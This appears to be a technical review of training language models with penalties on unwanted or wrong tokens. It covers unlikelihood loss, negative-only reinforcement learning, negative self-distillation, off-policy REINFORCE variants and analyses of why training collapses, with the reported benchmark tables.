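Suppose developers ask the model for the capital of Australia many times and penalise "Sydney" whenever the model writes it. Each time, the subtracted loss pushes the token's logit down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. But the model writes "Sydney" in only a fraction p of its answers, so the average push per answer is proportional to p(1 − p).

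| Probability of "Sydney" | Push per occurrence in fixed text | Average push per sampled answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 0.0001 | 1.00 | 0.0001 |

This is the same push as in WGA with α = 1, so the logits diverge only logarithmically. In the earlier example of two equally likely tokens, the gap between the logits reaches 6.9 after 5,000 steps, compared with 999 on fixed text. However, individual pushes don't shrink, so a token with a probability of 0.0001 still gets almost the full push if the model writes it.

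Sampling also makes wrong marks less harmful. Suppose a faulty checker penalises every answer while "Sydney" has a probability of 0.20. The 20% of answers that are "Sydney" each push the token down by 0.80, and the other 80% each push it up by 0.20. Both effects average 0.16 over all answers, so they cancel. More generally, the penalty has no average effect at a position if the chance of a penalty doesn't depend on which token the model samples there. By contrast, penalising every token in fixed text would ruin the model.

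### Training on wrong answers alone

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested how far a model can improve through penalties alone. They used reinforcement learning on 7,500 mathematics problems. The model wrote eight answers to each, a program checked them, and training penalised every token of the wrong answers and ignored the correct ones. The table gives the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one attempt and at least once in 256 attempts.

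| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 256 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both (PPO, a standard method) | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Both, correct answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

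The penalty alone did about as well as standard reinforcement learning when the model had one attempt at each problem, and it preserved the variety in the model's answers that helps when it has many attempts. The AIME differences are less certain because the contest has only 30 problems, so the gap between 46.7% and 53.3% is just two problems.

A penalty on whole answers also applies to commas and ordinary words, which caused trouble when training on fixed text. The damage is limited when the model writes the answers itself, because a comma that doesn't affect whether the answer is right gets no push on average. Zhu and colleagues add that the push on a very likely token is small, and that the penalty on a problem stops once the model no longer gets it wrong.

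Zhu and colleagues conclude that the penalty refines what a model already knows. Their results with a second model, Qwen3-4B, fit this explanation. The model can either answer directly or reason at length first, and they trained it to answer directly. Training with penalties alone raised its MATH score to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with long reasoning, while training on correct answers alone brought no improvement.

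The method doesn't work for every model, though. In *A Gradient Perspective on RLVR Stability and Winner Advantage Policy Optimization*, YSS, Ren and colleagues (2026) trained SmolLM3-3B on penalised answers alone, and it learned quickly but later collapsed. Both groups seem to have used each batch of answers for about four updates, so the age of the samples probably doesn't explain the difference. Qwen's stronger mathematical knowledge might, since the model itself has to supply a better alternative to the penalised answer.

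### Sampling once and training repeatedly

Mu and colleagues bring penalties on a model's own mistakes into supervised fine-tuning. Their method, offline exploration-aware fine-tuning, prepares a model for later reinforcement learning in four steps:

1. Collect correct solutions from a stronger model and select 50,000 that the model to be trained finds fairly unlikely.
2. Train a copy of the model briefly on a small set of solutions, so that it can follow instructions, and let it attempt the problems.
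3. Select the 50,000 wrong attempts that the original model finds most likely.
4. Train the original model for six epochs, with the ordinary loss on the correct solutions and the unlikelihood loss on every token of the wrong ones.

Mu and colleagues multiply the unlikelihood loss by 0.0001 for stability, partly because they mistakenly worried about p/(1 − p). A copy of the model generates the wrong attempts, which then stay fixed for six epochs of training, so most of the protection that sampling would provide is lost.

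The table gives average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. "Many" means at least one correct answer in 64 or 128 attempts.

| Model and fine-tuning data | 1 attempt | Many | 1 attempt, after reinforcement learning | Many, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, random solutions | 20.2 | 64.0 | 22.7 | 62.9 |
| 1.5B, selected correct solutions | 26.2 | 69.0 | 28.4 | 68.2 |
| 1.5B, with penalty on wrong ones | 25.6 | 69.4 | 29.0 | 68.8 |
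| 7B, random solutions | 35.7 | 76.6 | 37.8 | 75.8 |
| 7B, selected correct solutions | 38.8 | 80.6 | 41.3 | 76.6 |
| 7B, with penalty on wrong ones | 37.0 | 79.1 | 41.3 | 74.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from selecting better correct solutions. The penalty slightly lowered the one-attempt score after fine-tuning. After reinforcement learning, it made a difference of 0.6 points in the smaller model and none in the larger one. However, it kept the 7-billion-parameter model's predictions more varied early in reinforcement learning, which was one of its purposes.

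The 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on AIME 2024 with heavier penalties. It scored 35.0 without the penalty, 35.4 with a weight of 0.0001, 26.7 with 0.0003 and 30.2 with 0.0005. If the harm grew steadily with the weight, the score would be lowest at 0.0005, so some of these differences probably reflect variation between training runs. The same loss worked at a weight of 1 on insecure code and false phrases, but there the marks covered only the tokens at fault.

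### A gate that spares ordinary words

Pei and colleagues keep the samples fresh and try to find the faulty tokens without knowing the right answer. In negative self-distillation, the model writes one solution to each problem, and two frozen copies of the original model then read it. The reference copy reads the solution with only the problem as context. The other copy, the negative teacher, also sees an instruction to reason badly, which the model has written for that problem. The instruction might describe a student who takes an impulsive shortcut and never checks the result.

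For each token in the solution, the method computes a gate,

G = max(0, negative teacher's probability − reference probability).

If the instruction to reason badly makes a token more likely, G is positive and training penalises the token. Otherwise G is zero. The penalty passes the unlikelihood loss through a sigmoid function, which simplifies to

G / (2 − p).

The fraction 1/(2 − p) lies between 0.5 and 1. Its push on the token's logit is G × p(1 − p)/(2 − p)², which falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1 and peaks at G/8 when p is 2/3.

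Suppose the instruction raises the reference probability of the word "clearly" from 0.05 to 0.35, so G is 0.30, and that of a comma from 0.97 to 0.98, so G is 0.01. The table gives the downward pushes at the start of training, when the model still matches the reference copy.

| Penalty | "clearly" | Comma |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikelihood loss | 0.050 | 0.970 |
| With the gate | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| With the gate and the sigmoid | 0.0037 | 0.0003 |

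Pei and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models on the MATH problems without using the answers. In the mode without long reasoning, the average score on seven benchmarks rose by 2.3 points for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, 7.5 for the 4-billion and 6.0 for the 8-billion. The best rival method gained 1.1, 1.3 and 1.9 points. The 4-billion model also used words such as "wait" and "actually" about twice as often, which suggests it checked its work more.

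Some of this gain may come from restoring behaviour the model already had. Before this training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 75.8 on AIME 2024 when it reasoned at length, while the trained model scored 35.8 without long reasoning. In long-reasoning mode, the method raised scores by 3.0 points on average, and OlympiadBench accounted for more than half of that gain.

The gate only partly spares ordinary words. Pei and colleagues found that its average value was 2.6 to 3.5 times as high on "style" tokens, such as punctuation and connecting words, as on numbers and mathematical symbols. The ratio was 5.4 for a comparable weighting from another self-training method, so the gate is an improvement, but it still gives more weight to the words it was supposed to filter out. This may not be a serious fault, since words such as "so" and "therefore" can mark a hasty conclusion.

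Replacing the instruction to reason badly with an irrelevant Wikipedia passage gave competitive results, so the gate may detect the effects of distraction in general rather than particular reasoning errors. Pei and colleagues did not compare accuracy with and without the gate or the sigmoid, so the contribution of each is unknown.

Pei and colleagues did remove a third safeguard, a term with a weight of 0.01 that keeps the model close to the reference copy. Without it, the 4-billion-parameter model's predictions swung back and forth and training collapsed after about 120 steps, even with fresh samples, a bounded loss and a gate. They describe the term as an estimate of a KL divergence, but as printed, it instead raises, on average, the sum of each token's probability times its reference probability. This favours the tokens to which the reference copy gives the highest probability.

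### When the samples are old

Sampling is slow, so developers often train on answers that an earlier version of the model wrote. The older the answers are, the more they resemble fixed text, so several methods weaken the penalty.

REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement-learning method, weights each answer by its reward minus a baseline, usually the average reward. Asymmetric REINFORCE, which Arnal and colleagues proposed in 2025, lowers that baseline. If half the answers are right, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, the baseline is 0.5 and the weights are +0.5 and −0.5. Lowering the baseline by 0.2 changes them to +0.7 and −0.3. On fresh samples, this has no effect on average, for the same reason that penalising every answer has none. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that on old samples, lowering the baseline amounts to adding some imitation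 of the older model's answers. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) gives the intuition that mistakes the current model would no longer make are not especially worth learning from.

The gains seem modest. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) reports a comparison on old samples in which Asymmetric REINFORCE averaged 48.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks. GRPO, a widely used method that compares each answer with others to the same problem, averaged 46.4. Asymmetric REINFORCE scored lower than GRPO on all three competition benchmarks (AMC and two years of AIME) and higher on the other four.

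Le Roux and colleagues use a different remedy in Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE. They multiply the penalty on a bad response by its current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled, and cap this factor at 1. A response that has become 100 times less likely since it was sampled gets a hundredth of the penalty.

Human-written text has no sampling probability to divide by. *ASymPO* (2026) warns that without one, good and bad responses can enter the loss on different scales, which upsets the balance between them and destabilises training. In active forgetting, a developer could divide by the base model's probability instead, because the scoring step has already computed it. Doing this for each token would work much like token-level NPO.

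### Which penalised tokens cause the collapse?

In *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, Tian, Xie and Wei (2026) examine why training on old samples collapses. They used each set of answers for 1,024 updates instead of the usual four. GRPO normally uses clipping, which stops penalising a token once its probability falls below 80% of its value at sampling. With answers this old, normal clipping discarded so much of the training signal that learning stalled. With looser clipping, the model learned faster at first, but training then collapsed.

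They then looked for the tokens responsible. They called a penalised token a trigger if its probability had fallen below a ten-thousandth of its value when it was sampled, and they tried leaving out different parts of the bad answers.

| Left out of training | Result |
|---|---|
| Nothing | collapse |
| Only the triggers | collapse |
| Only the other tokens after the first trigger | stable |
| The whole bad answer once it contains a trigger | stable |

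The triggers do little harm, because GRPO multiplies each push by the ratio of the token's current probability to its old one, and that ratio is tiny for a trigger. This doesn't protect the tokens after a trigger. Suppose a model once began half its solutions to a problem with "Assume", and training has cut this to one in 100,000. The words that follow "Assume" may be as likely as ever once it has been written, so GRPO keeps penalising them at full strength. Fresh samples would almost never contain those words.

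Tian and colleagues dropped the whole bad answer, which removed at most about 4% of the tokens on average. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, their method averaged 48.0% on five benchmarks, compared with 47.3% for ordinary GRPO and 41.8% for GRPO with the same old answers and normal clipping. They prove in an appendix that the mismatch between old and current openings can become arbitrarily large even when the later tokens look harmless, but only the experiment supports the claim that this mismatch causes collapse.

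YSS and colleagues tightened the clipping so that training discarded more of the penalised tokens whose probabilities had shifted, most of them unlikely. SmolLM3-3B still collapsed on questions that required searching several documents. Stricter clipping did not improve stability in tests with a Qwen and a Gemma model either.

To explain this, they call a token likely if its probability is at least the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens at that position. They trained SmolLM3-3B on one group of tokens at a time.

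| Tokens trained on | Entropy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Likely tokens in good answers | falls | stable, but progress soon stops |
| Unlikely tokens in good answers | rises | collapse into random text |
| Likely tokens in bad answers | rises | collapse into random text |
| Unlikely tokens in bad answers | falls | early gains, then repetitive text |

The last row is consistent with the squeezing effect. In normal training, penalising unlikely tokens lowers entropy, which offsets the rise from penalising likely ones. Strict clipping removes many of the unlikely penalised tokens and leaves the likely ones, so entropy rises and the text becomes random.

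Their remedy is to drop the penalty and train only on answers that score above average. This version never collapsed in 12 combinations of model and data set, while DAPO, a variant of GRPO, collapsed in six. The penalty-free version scored highest in five of the six combinations that required searching documents. In the six mathematics combinations it trailed the best method by 0.3 to 3.2 points, so ignoring bad answers sometimes lowers scores slightly.

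The two papers agree on the main observation that removing the penalised tokens whose probabilities have fallen furthest does not prevent collapse. Of the remaining tokens, Tian and colleagues attribute the collapse to those after a trigger, while YSS and colleagues attribute it to likely tokens wherever they occur. Both could be right, because many words after an unlikely opening are easy to predict and therefore likely. Masking only the likely tokens after a trigger in one run, and only the unlikely ones in another, would help separate the explanations.

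Normal clipping only slowed learning in Tian and colleagues' experiment, while stricter clipping coincided with collapse in the other. These results don't directly contradict each other, because the models, tasks and age of the samples all differed.

### What this means for scattered tokens in fixed text

Tian and colleagues' result is mostly reassuring for a single noisy token. After "Sydney", the text continues with positive tokens, and the gradient from learning them shrinks as the model improves. The risk is greater when several negative tokens occur in a row, as in "Great question!". Once "Great" has become very unlikely as an opening, penalising "question" after it can hardly improve what the model writes, but it still changes the shared parameters. A program could skip the later penalties in a sequence of negative tokens once the first token has become rare enough. In a single epoch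 with a small λ, the first token would seldom become that rare, because training penalises each passage only once.

Multiplying the penalty by p, as WGA does with α = 1, imitates sampling at the penalised token but doesn't account for the chance that the model would write the preceding text. With an average loss of 0.62 per token, the model gives a 100-token response a probability of about 10⁻²⁷, so even before training it would practically never write that exact passage. The effect of penalising fixed text therefore depends on what the model carries over to similar contexts, whichever loss the developer uses.

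YSS and colleagues' result suggests changing the ceiling on each token's loss described earlier, because the ceiling removes unlikely tokens from the penalty and leaves the likely ones, much as strict clipping does. The positive tokens in active forgetting usually lower entropy, which should offset some of the increase from penalising likely tokens. A developer could also skip negative tokens with a probability above, say, 0.75, since many of them are ordinary words wrongly labelled as negative. In the Australian example, this would exempt "question" and the exclamation mark but keep the penalty on "Sydney".

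Such a limit would also exempt errors the model is confident about, such as "Sydney" with a probability of 0.95. Sampling handles these errors better because the model makes them in almost every answer, but a person or program then has to check the answers.
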